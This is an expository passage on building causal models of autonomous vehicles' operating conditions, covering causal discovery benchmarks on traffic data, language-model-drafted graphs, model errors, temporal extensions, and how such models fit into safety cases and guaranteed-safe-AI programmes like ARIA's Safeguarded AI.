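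Maier and colleagues call CausalOps a first draft. They report no costs or measured benefits, and in 2023 the software for continuously developing and updating causal models did not yet exist.

### What data can test

Suppose that a weather station and a road sensor produce these invented figures:

| | Wet road | Dry road |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 18% | 2% |
| No rain | 8% | 72% |

The table fits a graph with an arrow from rain to wetness, where it rains 20% of the time and the road is wet 90% of the time when it rains and 10% when it doesn't. It fits a graph with the arrow reversed equally well, where the road is wet 26% of the time and it rains 69% of the time when the road is wet and 3% when it is dry. An intervention would show which graph is right, as with the slippery test track earlier, because the reversed graph wrongly predicts that wetting the road with a hose raises the chance of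 rain from 20% to 69%.

With three or more variables, data can refute some graphs, as in the earlier check on whether rain affects stopping distance only through friction. But a graph that passes may still be wrong. The reversed chain passes the same check, and so does a graph in which friction causes both rain and stopping distance. Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class, and independence tests can't distinguish between them. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so it passes every such test.

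Sometimes the tests do reveal the direction of an arrow. Suppose rain and spilt oil both make roads slippery and are otherwise unrelated. Among slippery roads, the ones without rain are more likely to have oil on them. If no other variables are involved, two variables that are unrelated overall but related once we know a third must both have arrows pointing to the third.

Causal discovery algorithms use patterns like these to build a graph from data. Many assume faithfulness, meaning that any independence in the data reflects a missing arrow rather than two effects cancelling out. The invented trip records from earlier come close to violating this assumption, because drivers' caution offset most of the danger of rain. The remaining difference between rainy and dry trips could easily be due to chance, so an algorithm might delete the arrow from rain to hard braking.

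Further assumptions can help show which of two variables is the cause. If an effect is a multiple of its cause plus random noise unrelated to that cause, fitting the relationship backwards leaves noise that is related to the supposed cause, unless the true cause and the noise are both normally distributed. Timing also helps, since causes come before their effects, but it can mislead because a barometer falls before it rains without causing the rain.

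An algorithm can't try every graph. Three variables can form 25 graphs without loops, five can form 29,281, and ten can form about 4 × 10^18.

### Discovery algorithms on real traffic

*Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour* (Howard and Kunze, 2023) tested ten causal discovery algorithms on a simple problem in which one car follows another and a third drives independently. The follower reacts when the leader speeds up or slows down, so the correct graph has one arrow, from leader to follower. The algorithms were given only the three cars' speeds or accelerations.

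The researchers selected 50 scenes by hand from recordings made in Palo Alto, California. A program found another 3,395 in highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. They also generated artificial scenes. They scored each algorithm by

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct arrows it found, FP the number of false arrows and FN the number of correct arrows it missed. A perfect graph scores 1. Finding the correct arrow along with two false ones scores 0.5, and tossing a coin for each of the six possible arrows would score about 0.24 on average.

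The best algorithm had an average score of about 0.565 on real traffic, which Howard and Kunze call clearly unacceptable for automated driving. Two algorithms failed in almost every case. Some algorithms scored close to 1 on the artificial scenes.

The artificial scenes were easier in at least two ways. Each had 12 interactions between leader and follower in 50 to 70 seconds, while the real scenes typically lasted 30 seconds or less and had at most a few interactions. The artificial follower always reacted after half a second, whereas real drivers' reaction times vary.

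Howard's doctoral thesis, *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions* (2025), revisits the benchmark with stricter rules for choosing scenes. Only 115 highD scenes qualified. Howard couldn't automatically establish which car had influenced which, so he scored the algorithms only on whether they linked the right pair. This casts some doubt on the 2023 scores for highD, which relied on the assumption that the leader always influenced the follower. He also warns that traffic lights and speed signs in the Palo Alto recordings can make several cars slow down one after another even when none is reacting to the others.

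The benchmark covers drivers' reactions over a few seconds. It doesn't test algorithms on ODD attributes such as rain and friction. Algorithms might do better on these, because developers can record them for months and the relationship between them is probably steadier.

### Simulation as a source of arrows

*Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (Howard and Kunze, 2023) uses a simulator to test how drivers react to each other, because researchers can't ask drivers on public roads to brake for no reason. Its program looks for decisions in recordings of real driving, such as a leader braking and then a follower braking. It then replays the scene without the first decision, without the second, and without both.

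Suppose the leader and the follower both braked. The follower would have crashed if it hadn't braked when the leader did, but nobody would have crashed if neither had braked. The program then treats the leader's braking as the reason the follower had to brake, and draws an arrow from the leader's braking to the follower's.

On 3,396 highD scenes, the best version of this method scored 0.649, about 0.2 higher than the best earlier algorithm. It took 3.16 seconds per scene on average, while the earlier algorithm took 0.407 seconds. A more complex version, which also used how close the cars came to colliding and how fast they were going, scored 0.514.

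The improvement depends on assumptions about physics and drivers, chiefly that drivers act to avoid collisions. If one driver slows down out of courtesy to let another merge, with no risk of collision, the best version has no basis for drawing an arrow. ODD developers would face the same problem with any simulator. If the simulator adds rain to the camera images but leaves the tyres' grip unchanged, no number of runs will reveal an effect of rain on braking.

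### Graphs drafted by language models

A language model can draft a graph from the names and descriptions of the variables. *DMCD* (2026) combines such drafts with statistical methods. It is hard to know how good the drafts are, because the standard test graphs have been online for years and a model may have memorised them.

*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) checked this by asking gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to list the arrows of well-known networks. It recalled Asia, a small textbook network about lung disease, almost perfectly. It listed 15 arrows for another network, but only two were right. It got none right for a third and returned an empty list for a fourth. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) also found strong signs of memorisation in widely used tests, as well as lower scores on larger graphs.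 *DMCD*'s checks found no evidence that memory explained its results, so the problem may depend on the model and the network.

In August 2026, *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* evaluated freely downloadable models on a narrower task: deciding whether one variable directly causes another. The evaluation covered six of the 35 graphs in its benchmark. The scoring is also uncertain, because the creators of the published graphs chose how much detail to include, and an arrow scored as an error may be a reasonable causal claim.

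Each question in the evaluation covered one pair of variables, and nothing prevented loops. For an ODD, a language model might reasonably answer yes when asked whether rain causes slippery roads, whether slippery roads cause long stops, and whether rain causes long stops. Drawing all three arrows would give rain a direct effect on long stops, which the engineers may not intend.

None of the networks named in these tests describes an ODD. A language model also won't have information about how a company's unreleased camera behaves in fog unless somebody gives it the test results. It could still help by suggesting variables for the experts to accept or reject.

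### How a model can be wrong

A causal graph may leave out a common cause of two variables. Suppose that older roads have both faded lane lines and worn, slippery asphalt, so a shuttle's records show longer stopping distances on roads with faded lines. The developer overlooks the road's age and draws an arrow from faded lines to stopping distance, perhaps thinking that the software brakes late when it can't see the lines. The model will then predict that repainting the lines shortens stopping distances, even though the road will be as slippery as before.

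An arrow may point the wrong way. Suppose the shuttle slows down whenever its camera software reports low confidence. High speed will then go with high confidence in the records, but a model with an arrow from speed to confidence would wrongly predict that speeding up raises the software's confidence.

A variable may be too coarse. In the measurements by Volkmann and colleagues, friction was below 0.45 on 81% of wet cobblestones but almost never on wet asphalt. If 10% of a city's streets are cobbled and the rest are asphalt, a wet street has about an 8% chance of friction that low. In an old town where 60% are cobbled, the chance is about 49%. A model that records only whether a street is wet, with probabilities estimated in the first city, would still predict 8% in the old town.

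The equation may be wrong outside the range of the measurements, even if every arrow in the graph is right. Suppose a developer measures the bus's stopping distance on a wet track at three speeds and fits a straight line. In this example, the true distances come from the braking formula, with a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a reaction time of half a second.

| Speed | True stopping distance | Straight line |
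|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5.7 m | 4.6 m |
| 10 m/s | 17.7 m | 19.9 m |
| 15 m/s | 36.2 m | 35.1 m |
| 25 m/s (not measured) | 92.1 m | 65.6 m |

The line is off by at most about 2 metres at the measured speeds, but at 25 m/s it is 26 metres too short. A physicist would know to use a curve here, but nobody knows which curve describes how spray affects a neural network's ability to detect cyclists.

Finally, there may be no data for rare events. If a city had no freezing rain while the shuttle was collecting records, the model's table will have an empty row. Software may fill that row with default values, such as equal probabilities for every outcome, which look like any other numbers in the table. Experts can replace them with estimates, but if they can only say that the chance of a failed stop is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the predicted risk in freezing rain is uncertain by a factor of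 ten. Even 300 successful stops in freezing rain would leave a failure rate of 1% plausible.

Wrong arrows and missing causes may go unnoticed in ordinary operation, because the model can still predict well while conditions stay the same. They show up when somebody changes something, such as the paint, the speed or the city, and a safety claim about the changed system may then be wrong too.

### Time, feedback and changing traffic

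As with the warehouse robot, an SCM with a fixed list of variables and no loops is awkward for modelling traffic. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (Howard and Kunze, 2024) proposes extensions to handle time, changes in the number of road users, and feedback between them.

Copying every variable for every moment, the usual way to avoid loops, would take 25,000 variables for a ten-second scene with five cars, 20 variables per car and 25 frames a second. Howard and Kunze keep a single set of 100, with a clock and special variables that look up the previous moment. For example, a car's speed v depends on its acceleration a and its speed one time step Δt earlier:

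v(t) = v(t − Δt) + a(t) × Δt

Speed depends on its own value one time step earlier, so nothing causes itself, even though the graph appears to have a loop. The graph stays the same size, but the recorded values still take up memory.

The same idea deals with feedback between drivers. The highD frames are 40 milliseconds apart, and people take about 220 milliseconds to react, so one driver's action always comes at least a few frames before another's response. If the records had only one frame per second, two drivers could react to each other within a single frame, and the graph would contain a loop again.

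Howard and Kunze also add "socket variables", which let engineers connect models and separate them again. An engineer could replace the controller in a car's model without rebuilding the rest.

For road users who come and go, their proof works one moment at a time:

1. Start with a model that is accurate at the first moment. There is no earlier moment for it to get wrong.
2. When a car arrives, add it with a switch that makes it contribute nothing before its arrival time. The new model covers the present and still gives the right answers for the past.
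3. At each later moment, extend the car's departure time if it is still there. Once it leaves, stop extending the time, and the switch makes it contribute nothing from then on.

The latest model is therefore accurate for every moment so far, a property Howard and Kunze call "retrospective causal stationarity". The proof assumes that the equations are right, and getting them right is the hardest part when they describe how people drive. The proof also covers only the past, because nobody knows which cars will arrive next.

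This suits crash investigation, the main purpose of their model. They demonstrated it on one scene, which they made by altering recorded traffic so that two cars collided. One car merged into the other's path after the other had begun braking. In the simulation, the crash didn't happen if the merging car stayed in its lane. If the braking car hadn't braked, it would have hit a different vehicle. They concluded that the merging driver seemed more to blame.

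Howard's thesis combines the extensions with a way of estimating what each driver wants, such as going faster or keeping a safe distance. The combined system can represent more than the 2023 simulation method, but the two performed about equally well at finding links between drivers.

An ODD has to cover future traffic, so a developer may prefer a summary such as the number of pedestrians within 50 metres, which needs only one variable however many people there are. But this summary leaves out whether they are waiting at the kerb or running into the road.

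### Hidden causes in robot planning

The adjustment formula from the trip records worked because the records included the weather. A robot's records may not include the common cause at all. Suppose that workers choose a warehouse robot's route, and that they can see whether the floor in a short aisle is wet but the robot can't. The floor is wet 30% of the time. The robot slips on 1% of its trips through the aisle when it is dry and 20% when it is wet. The workers use the aisle whenever it is dry and only 10% of the time when it is wet, so the records show a slip rate of

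(0.7 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.2) / 0.73 ≈ 1.8%

If the robot starts choosing its own route and always takes the aisle, the rate will be

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 6.7%

Nobody can calculate the second figure from records of routes and slips alone.

Cannizzaro's thesis addresses this problem by extending a standard method of planning under uncertainty to allow for hidden common causes of actions and outcomes. In this method, the robot tracks how probable each possible state of the world is. According to Howard and Kunze, the 2023 version of this work covered a single robot in a world made of grid squares, which is much simpler than a busy warehouse.

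The thesis also develops a causal model for robots that handle objects and a method that uses counterfactuals to explain afterwards why a task went as it did. These methods help a robot use a causal model better, but someone still has to suspect that the floor matters and find out how often it is wet.

### The cost of another variable

Adding a variable can fix a missing cause or a coarse category, but it also gives experts more probabilities to estimate. Suppose a model has 20 effects, each with three direct causes, and each cause has three levels. The experts have to supply 3^3 = 27 probability distributions for each effect, or 540 in total. At two minutes each, that takes 18 hours. If every effect gets a fourth three-level cause, the total rises to 1,620 distributions and 54 hours. An equation can replace a table and needs only a few constants, but its form may be wrong.

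The amount of computation also grows with the number of cars. If each car makes two decisions, Howard and Kunze's simulation method has up to 12 pairs of decisions to test with three cars and up to 760 with 20. If the time grew in proportion, the average scene would take more than three minutes instead of about three seconds. Maier and colleagues list fast enough calculation as an unsolved research problem for counterfactual questions in general.

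A developer can leave a variable out and treat its effect as random variation, but this widens the uncertainty. In the bus example, pavement type is part of the random variation in grip on wet roads. Adding it to the model could raise the speed limit on asphalt and lower it on cobblestones, much as a friction sensor's readings did. This is probably worth the extra measurements if the bus's map already includes the pavement type. If the bus had to recognise the pavement with its camera, the developer would also have to model how often the camera gets it wrong.

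## What can a causal ODD guarantee in a safety case?

Suppose the developer of the driverless bus corrects the model as far as possible, then uses it to prove that the bus can stop within its clear sight at least 99% of the time on wet roads, at every permitted speed and on every bend. The proof applies only to the model's equations, so the safety case also needs evidence that they describe the real bus and its roads.

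### What a proof covers

The claim that the bus is safe within its ODD combines three narrower claims:

- Consistency: the model's definitions, rules and equations don't contradict each other.
- Compliance: the modelled bus meets its safety limit in every context the ODD permits.
- Realism: the real bus and its surroundings behave as the model describes.

Software can check consistency, and could have caught the conflicting speed rules for the self-parking car. Burton and colleagues recommend causal models partly because these models allow more rigorous statements about whether safety requirements are complete and consistent. However, completeness can only be relative to the model's variables.

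Mathematics can establish compliance even when the ODD contains infinitely many contexts. The bus's speed limits on wet roads assume a friction of 0.3, which 99% of wet roads in the example meet or exceed. The stopping distance d(v, μ) rises with speed v and falls as friction μ increases. The developer chose the limit v_max so that the bus needs exactly the clear sight S when the friction is 0.3. For any speed up to v_max and any friction of at least 0.3, therefore,

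d(v, μ) ≤ d(v_max, 0.3) = S

The bus stops in time whenever the friction is at least 0.3, which is the case at least 99% of the time. This holds for every length of clear sight, whether 25 metres or 73.2 metres, and no number of test runs could cover every length.

No such argument can show that the model is realistic. The bus model leaves out the loss of grip at higher speeds on wet roads. Its speed limit for 100 metres of clear sight is 22.8 m/s. If the friction at that speed is really 0.25 on a road where the model assumes 0.3, the bus needs 117 metres to stop. It would hit a fallen tree that came into view 100 metres ahead, even though the proof contains no mistake.

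Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a design. SRI's *Assurance Cases* similarly describes it as establishing that one formal model, typically of an implementation, is consistent with another, typically of a specification. This result is one item of evidence in a safety case. SRI proposes judging the case's reasoning steps by logic and its evidence by epistemology, the study of what justifies a belief. The reasoning in a case could therefore be valid even if the friction measurements supporting it were poor.

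Engineers can write the conditions into the guarantee. In an assume-guarantee contract, a component guarantees a result provided that certain assumptions hold, and one component's guarantee can serve as another's assumption. For example, the bus's monitor might guarantee that the bus is inside its ODD, and the braking controller's guarantee of stopping in time would assume this. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* links its layers in this way, so leaving the ODD invalidates every later guarantee, regardless of what the machine can physically do. The monitor estimates the probability of being outside the ODD and uses it to set safety margins, but the final decision to allow an action is yes or no, partly because random verdicts would make the system's records harder to audit.

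### When the model doesn't hold

Let H be a harmful event in a given hour and M the condition that the model holds. Then

P(H) = P(H | M) × P(M) + P(H | not M) × P(not M)

Here is an illustrative case. A proof limits harm to 1 in 10 million hours if the model holds. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it doesn't, and harm then occurs once in 1,000 hours. The overall rate is

0.999 × 0.0000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000011

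or about 1.1 harms per million hours, which is eleven times the proven figure. The next table shows what the developer would gain from different improvements.

| Improvement | Harms per million hours |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 |
| A proof of a limit ten times lower | 1.01 |
| A model ten times less likely to fail | 0.2 |
| Harm ten times less likely when the model fails | 0.2 |

A stronger proof barely changes the total, because nearly all the risk comes from the hours in which the proof doesn't apply.

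The 1 in 1,000 chance could mean that conditions depart from the model in one hour out of every thousand. It could also mean that the developer is 99.9% sure of the model, but that if the model is wrong, it is wrong all the time. Both readings give about 1.1 expected harms over a million hours. But under the second, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of about 1,000 harms in that time, and a regulator might reasonably worry more about that than about occasional harms at a steady rate.

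Early operation would expose a model that was wrong all the time. If harm occurred once in 1,000 hours, the chance of getting through 5,000 hours without any would be under 1%. Completing 5,000 hours without harm would therefore reduce the developer's doubt from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 150,000. The developer would learn almost nothing about occasional departures from those hours, since such departures cause harm only about once in a million hours.

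The harm rate when the model fails is the hardest number to justify, because the developer can't use the model to calculate it. The most cautious assumption is that every hour in which the model fails ends in harm. The total harm rate then rises to about 1 in 1,000 hours, and the proof makes hardly any difference to it.

Undetected ODD exits add another term. Say that the bus spends 1 hour in 10,000 outside its ODD without detecting it, perhaps on black ice, and that harm occurs there once in 100 hours. In harms per million hours, the total is now

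0.1 + 1 + 1 = 2.1

To reduce this term, the developer would need a better monitor, or a bus that drives more slowly whenever ice is possible. Better equations would not help, because the model may already be right about the danger of ice. Exits that the bus does detect also carry some risk.

### How much testing a model can save

A developer could skip the model and simply count collisions. If the average distance between collisions is L, and collisions happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of driving n kilometres without one is

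P(no collisions) = e^(−n/L)

To support a claim of at least 3.85 million km between collisions with 95% confidence, the developer needs n large enough to bring this chance down to 5% when L is 3.85 million:

n = 3.85 million × ln 20 ≈ 11.5 million km

A hundred buses covering 200 km a day each would take about 19 months to drive 11.5 million km. A single collision in that time would raise the required distance to about 18.3 million km. If the buses' true collision rate were half the target, they would have a 22% chance of completing the 11.5 million km without a collision. If the developer changed the software in a way that might affect safety, it could not simply add the kilometres driven before the change to those driven after it.

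Large fleets can drive such distances. The analysis of Waymo's insurance claims covered 25.3 million miles (about 41 million km). But a company has to put many vehicles on the road before it has that evidence, and it needs much more evidence for rarer harms. To support the limit of 1 in 10 million hours directly, a hundred buses would have to run day and night for about 34 years without harming anyone.

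In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that the most critical conventional systems are usually required to fail less than once in a billion demands. They argue that testing alone can't justify such figures, and that engineers must also understand almost completely how the system works. They consider that level of understanding infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment and its internal workings are opaque.

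A causal model can reduce the amount of testing by splitting a rare event into more common ones. In this invented example, the bus hits a fallen tree only if it detects the tree late and the road is very slippery. The target is at most one collision per 10 million trees. Testing this directly would take 30 million encounters. If the two causes are independent, the developer can instead show that

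- late detection happens in at most 1 encounter in 10,000, which takes 30,000 tests without a late detection;
- the road is very slippery in at most 1 encounter in 1,000, which takes 3,000 road measurements without a very slippery one.

Multiplying the two limits gives a combined limit of 1 in 10 million from 33,000 tests. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

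The saving depends on a missing arrow. If heavy rain both hides trees and makes roads slippery, late detection might happen in 1 out of 100 encounters on very slippery roads. The collision rate would then be

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

which is a hundred times the target. The developer could avoid assuming independence by running the 30,000 detection tests on very slippery roads, with the kinds of weather that make them so. This costs no more tests, but somebody has to realise that rain affects both, and a sprinkler on a test track may not reproduce the spray from a lorry.

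The model can also let the developer reuse some evidence when the bus changes. After a change of tyres, the developer would repeat the friction measurements but could keep the detection results, provided that the tyres don't affect detection. The developer couldn't keep part of a total of collision-free kilometres in this way, because the total doesn't separate friction from detection.

The causal model itself still has to be tested. To claim that conditions depart from it in at most 1 hour out of 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 representative hours in which the model's predictions matched what happened. Collecting that many hours is manageable, but someone must be able to recognise a mismatch. The bus rarely brakes hard, so on most trips a wrong friction equation would have no visible effect. Rare weather such as freezing rain would also hardly appear in those hours.

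### Where the model enters the argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines several kinds of argument into one safety case for a whole system. The part about the vehicle follows the pattern in the University of York's SACE guidance (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) and covers hazards, risks and controls such as backup systems, monitoring and human oversight. Companion guidance, AMLAS, covers machine-learning components built for a specific purpose, such as recognising pedestrians.

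A causal ODD would fit mainly into the SACE part, where it could justify the speed limits and explain which conditions make each hazard more likely. It could also supply requirements for the AMLAS part, such as the detection distance the shuttle needs on wet roads. A reviewer could trace that requirement to the braking equation.

The safety case also needs an ethical argument. Habli and colleagues want developers to justify trade-offs between safety and other principles, such as fairness, to the people affected. Suppose the bus's average risk is acceptable, but most of the risk falls on people crossing one poorly lit street. A causal model that included street lighting could show this, but it couldn't determine whether those people should have to accept the risk.

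Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, sets out the steps of a safety argument in more detail. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe its five building blocks. The bus examples in this table are illustrative.

| Building block | Purpose | Example for the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Make an abstract claim specific | "Safe on country roads" becomes "able to stop within its clear sight" |
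| Substitution | Replace a claim with an equivalent or more useful one | "Able to stop within its clear sight" becomes "the margin m is zero or more" |
| Decomposition | Split a claim into simpler ones | Treat wet and dry roads separately |
| Calculation | Support a claim with numbers | Derive the limit of 15.7 m/s from a friction of 0.3 |
| Evidence incorporation | Bring in tests or analysis | Measure friction on a wet track |

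A step in the argument may need a "side claim" to justify it. For example, replacing "able to stop" with "the margin is zero or more" is reasonable only if the braking formula is realistic for this bus, so the argument includes that as a side claim.

The framework also has "defeaters", explicit counter-arguments that the developer must each either answer or openly accept as a remaining risk. For the bus, one defeater would be the loss of grip at higher speeds, which the developer could answer with new measurements or a lower speed limit.

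A causal graph is a good source of defeaters, because a reviewer can go through the missing arrows and ask whether each should be there. The reviewer would still have to think of missing variables, such as spilt oil, without help from the graph.

Chen and colleagues at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve try to make the search for gaps more systematic. They divide development into requirements, testing and the period after launch, and each of these into stages. At each stage, they apply a checklist from manufacturing that covers people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This should stop a team from forgetting to ask about measurement errors, for example, but the team still needs someone who knows enough about a subject such as tyres to raise the right objection.

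The goal of Assurance 2.0 is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible new information would overturn the safety judgement. This standard is very demanding for a bus on public roads. Burton and colleagues expect some uncertainty to remain because the environment and the system are so complex. They recommend revising the argument repeatedly and being open about how strong or weak its claims are.

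It is also uncertain how much safety cases themselves improve safety. Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other industries followed after their own disasters. Habli and colleagues favour the approach but acknowledge that critics find no robust evidence that it works as a form of regulation. They say that organisations adopt safety cases because the idea seems sensible, not because the evidence is conclusive. The review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 warned that a safety case can become a paper exercise. A causal model could increase that danger if reviewers were impressed by the mathematics and didn't check the measurements.

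### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee to AI systems in general. In 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches that aim for high-assurance, quantitative safety guarantees. Each approach has three parts, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI* explains in plain terms. A world model describes how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system's proposed actions lead to acceptable outcomes according to the world model. In the bus example, these would be the causal model, the rule about stopping within the clear sight distance, and the proof that the speed limits satisfy that rule.

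The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, is supporting related work through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. In April 2025, a York team that included Burton and Zou received £460,000 from the programme for SAFER-ADS, a project that studies how developers could safely use frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, in an automated driving system (University of York, *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding*, 2025). The team planned to work in simulation, starting with narrow components such as object classifiers before moving to AI with a broader role. They also planned to write a safety case compatible with existing automotive standards.

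*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* proposes the structural causal world model (SCWM) as a basis for verifying guarantees, but doesn't claim to have produced a guarantee for a vehicle on the road. At least three members of the SAFER-ADS team helped write the paper.

ARIA's programme has since changed direction. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA planned to give a non-profit £18 million to develop the necessary machine learning, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists that part as cancelled in a "strategic pivot".

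In the May 2026 version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, its director, Ammann, says the programme changed because AI progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The £18 million went to tools that help AI agents write mathematical models and proofs, and the first applications will be in cybersecurity. Neither reason implies that guarantees for vehicles are impossible, and computer-controlled physical systems remain within the programme's scope.

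The new thesis still allows for causal questions. A specification could limit the probability of harm relative to what it would have been if the system had done nothing. The specification would have to define "doing nothing" carefully, because a bus that does nothing in a motorway lane is dangerous.

### Doubts about world models

In *Models Are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". Their more detailed objection concerns the model that an automated vehicle builds of its surroundings as it drives. They explain that assurance needs this model to be accurate, but the vehicle builds it with a perception system based on machine learning, and they maintain that nobody can assure the model's accuracy.

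An SCM that engineers write in advance is different because people can read and dispute its equations. Zou makes a similar contrast with learned world models, which often leave out operating assumptions, causal dependencies and safety constraints. But the objection still applies to part of the bus's safety case. The bus can get the length of clear road from a map, but only its perception system can detect the fallen tree, and a correct braking equation doesn't help if that system misses the tree.

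*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) adds that better calibration cannot recover a hazard the model leaves out. Calibration means making stated probabilities match actual frequencies. A developer could adjust the bus's friction probabilities until they matched every wet road in the records, and the model still could not represent a cyclist coming out of a side road. The paper suggests keeping safety conclusions conditional on their assumptions and passing the world model's predictions to a separate safety filter, which accepts, changes or rejects each proposed action under its own assumptions.

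Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) treats the validity of a learned environment as a matter for oversight in its own right. For the bus, an error in a shared friction equation would affect the tests, the simulations and the monitor, so their results could agree and still be wrong.

Supporters of formal guarantees accept much of this. Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must be able to audit both. An outsider also needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in question. A regulator checking the bus, for example, would want to know that it had the same tyres and software as the bus in the model.

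The programme also aims to represent uncertainty when nobody can give an exact probability. For instance, the developer might know only that between 0.5% and 5% of wet roads have a friction below 0.3. At 15.7 m/s, with 50 metres of clear sight, the developer could then guarantee only a 95% chance of stopping in time. This is weaker than the 99% in the original model, but it doesn't depend on a precise figure that nobody has measured. Another planned safeguard is to compare the system's observations with the mathematical model during operation and report anomalies that might affect safety.

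*New preprint*, from a separate group at the University of Florida, reports some progress in connecting a learned model to a real system. The researchers removed the randomness from a world model that predicts camera images. This made the images slightly worse, but it made the model easier to verify and its behaviour more relevant to the real world. The researchers say they could then transfer guarantees from the model to the real image-based system. Such a transfer still depends on evidence of how closely the model and the system match, and a bus on public roads would meet conditions that this evidence does not cover.

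Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust the AI less. They recommend surrounding it with simpler "guards", some of which engineers can verify by conventional means, and adding several layers of protection in case one fails. They concede that this is difficult for vehicles, because a guard that has to detect other road users may need machine learning too.

For the bus, a guard might be a separate radar that applies the brakes when something solid is close ahead. If it prevented nine out of ten harms in the hours when the model didn't hold, it would reduce the total in the earlier calculation from 1.1 to 0.2 per million hours without any change to the proof. But the developer would have to show that the guard still works in conditions where the model doesn't hold, such as heavy spray or a road too slippery for any brakes.
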